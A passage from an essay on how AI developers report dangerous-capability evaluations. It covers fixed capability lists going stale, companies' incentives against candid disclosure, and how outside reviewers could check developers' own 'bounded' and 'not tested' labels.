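But any fixed list goes out of date. Nine of the 40 capabilities in *AgentStripes* are "emerging" ones that have no recorded source and no rating scale of their own, which the paper lists as limitations. A capability that nobody has thought of won't be on the list. Developers could add a row for anything unexpected their testers noticed, and somebody would have to revise the list regularly.

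A company may also fear losing customers if it is candid. If it publishes 20 rows marked "not tested" and its rival publishes no table, the rival may look safer. The STREAM comparison had this effect to some extent. Reed and colleagues chose relatively detailed reports, partly because some other companies had published too little to grade. As a result, three of the more open companies received public criticism, while companies that had disclosed almost nothing received no score.

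Analysts could correct this by filling in the same table for every company and writing "no public evidence" wherever a company is silent. The companies that disclose the least would then have the most entries marked that way. Large customers could ask for a completed table before they sign a contract. Graders can also reward candour, as Staufer and colleagues did in their survey. Testers could get full marks for the item on review if they admitted that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why.

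This helps only if somebody completes the table for companies that won't, and if buyers read the result. A journalist with an hour to write a story may still report the 20 gaps. Legally requiring every large developer to complete the same table would be more reliable.

The hardest objection to answer is that readers may mistake a full template, or a high completeness score, for rigorous testing. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a developer could meet their standard with highly flawed tests, provided it described them well enough for outsiders to see the flaws. Outsiders may still struggle to see them, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks vary significantly in quality and that their validity can be difficult to judge. Even with a perfect description of the easier virology test, readers couldn't have learned from it how much better o3 was than o1.

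Specific questions give authors less room for empty answers. McCaslin and colleagues preferred questions such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, and avoided asking whether a report describes how a test was developed. The four labels could help in a similar way if outside reviewers could change them. A reviewer who found that the testers stopped after one prompt could narrow a "bounded" claim to that prompt and mark the rest "not tested".

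Such a review would require transcripts, access to the model and more than a few days, which outside testers often don't get. Without a review, the label is only the developer's opinion of its own evidence. Reviewers with limited time should start with the rows marked "bounded", because a mistake there makes the model look safer than it is.
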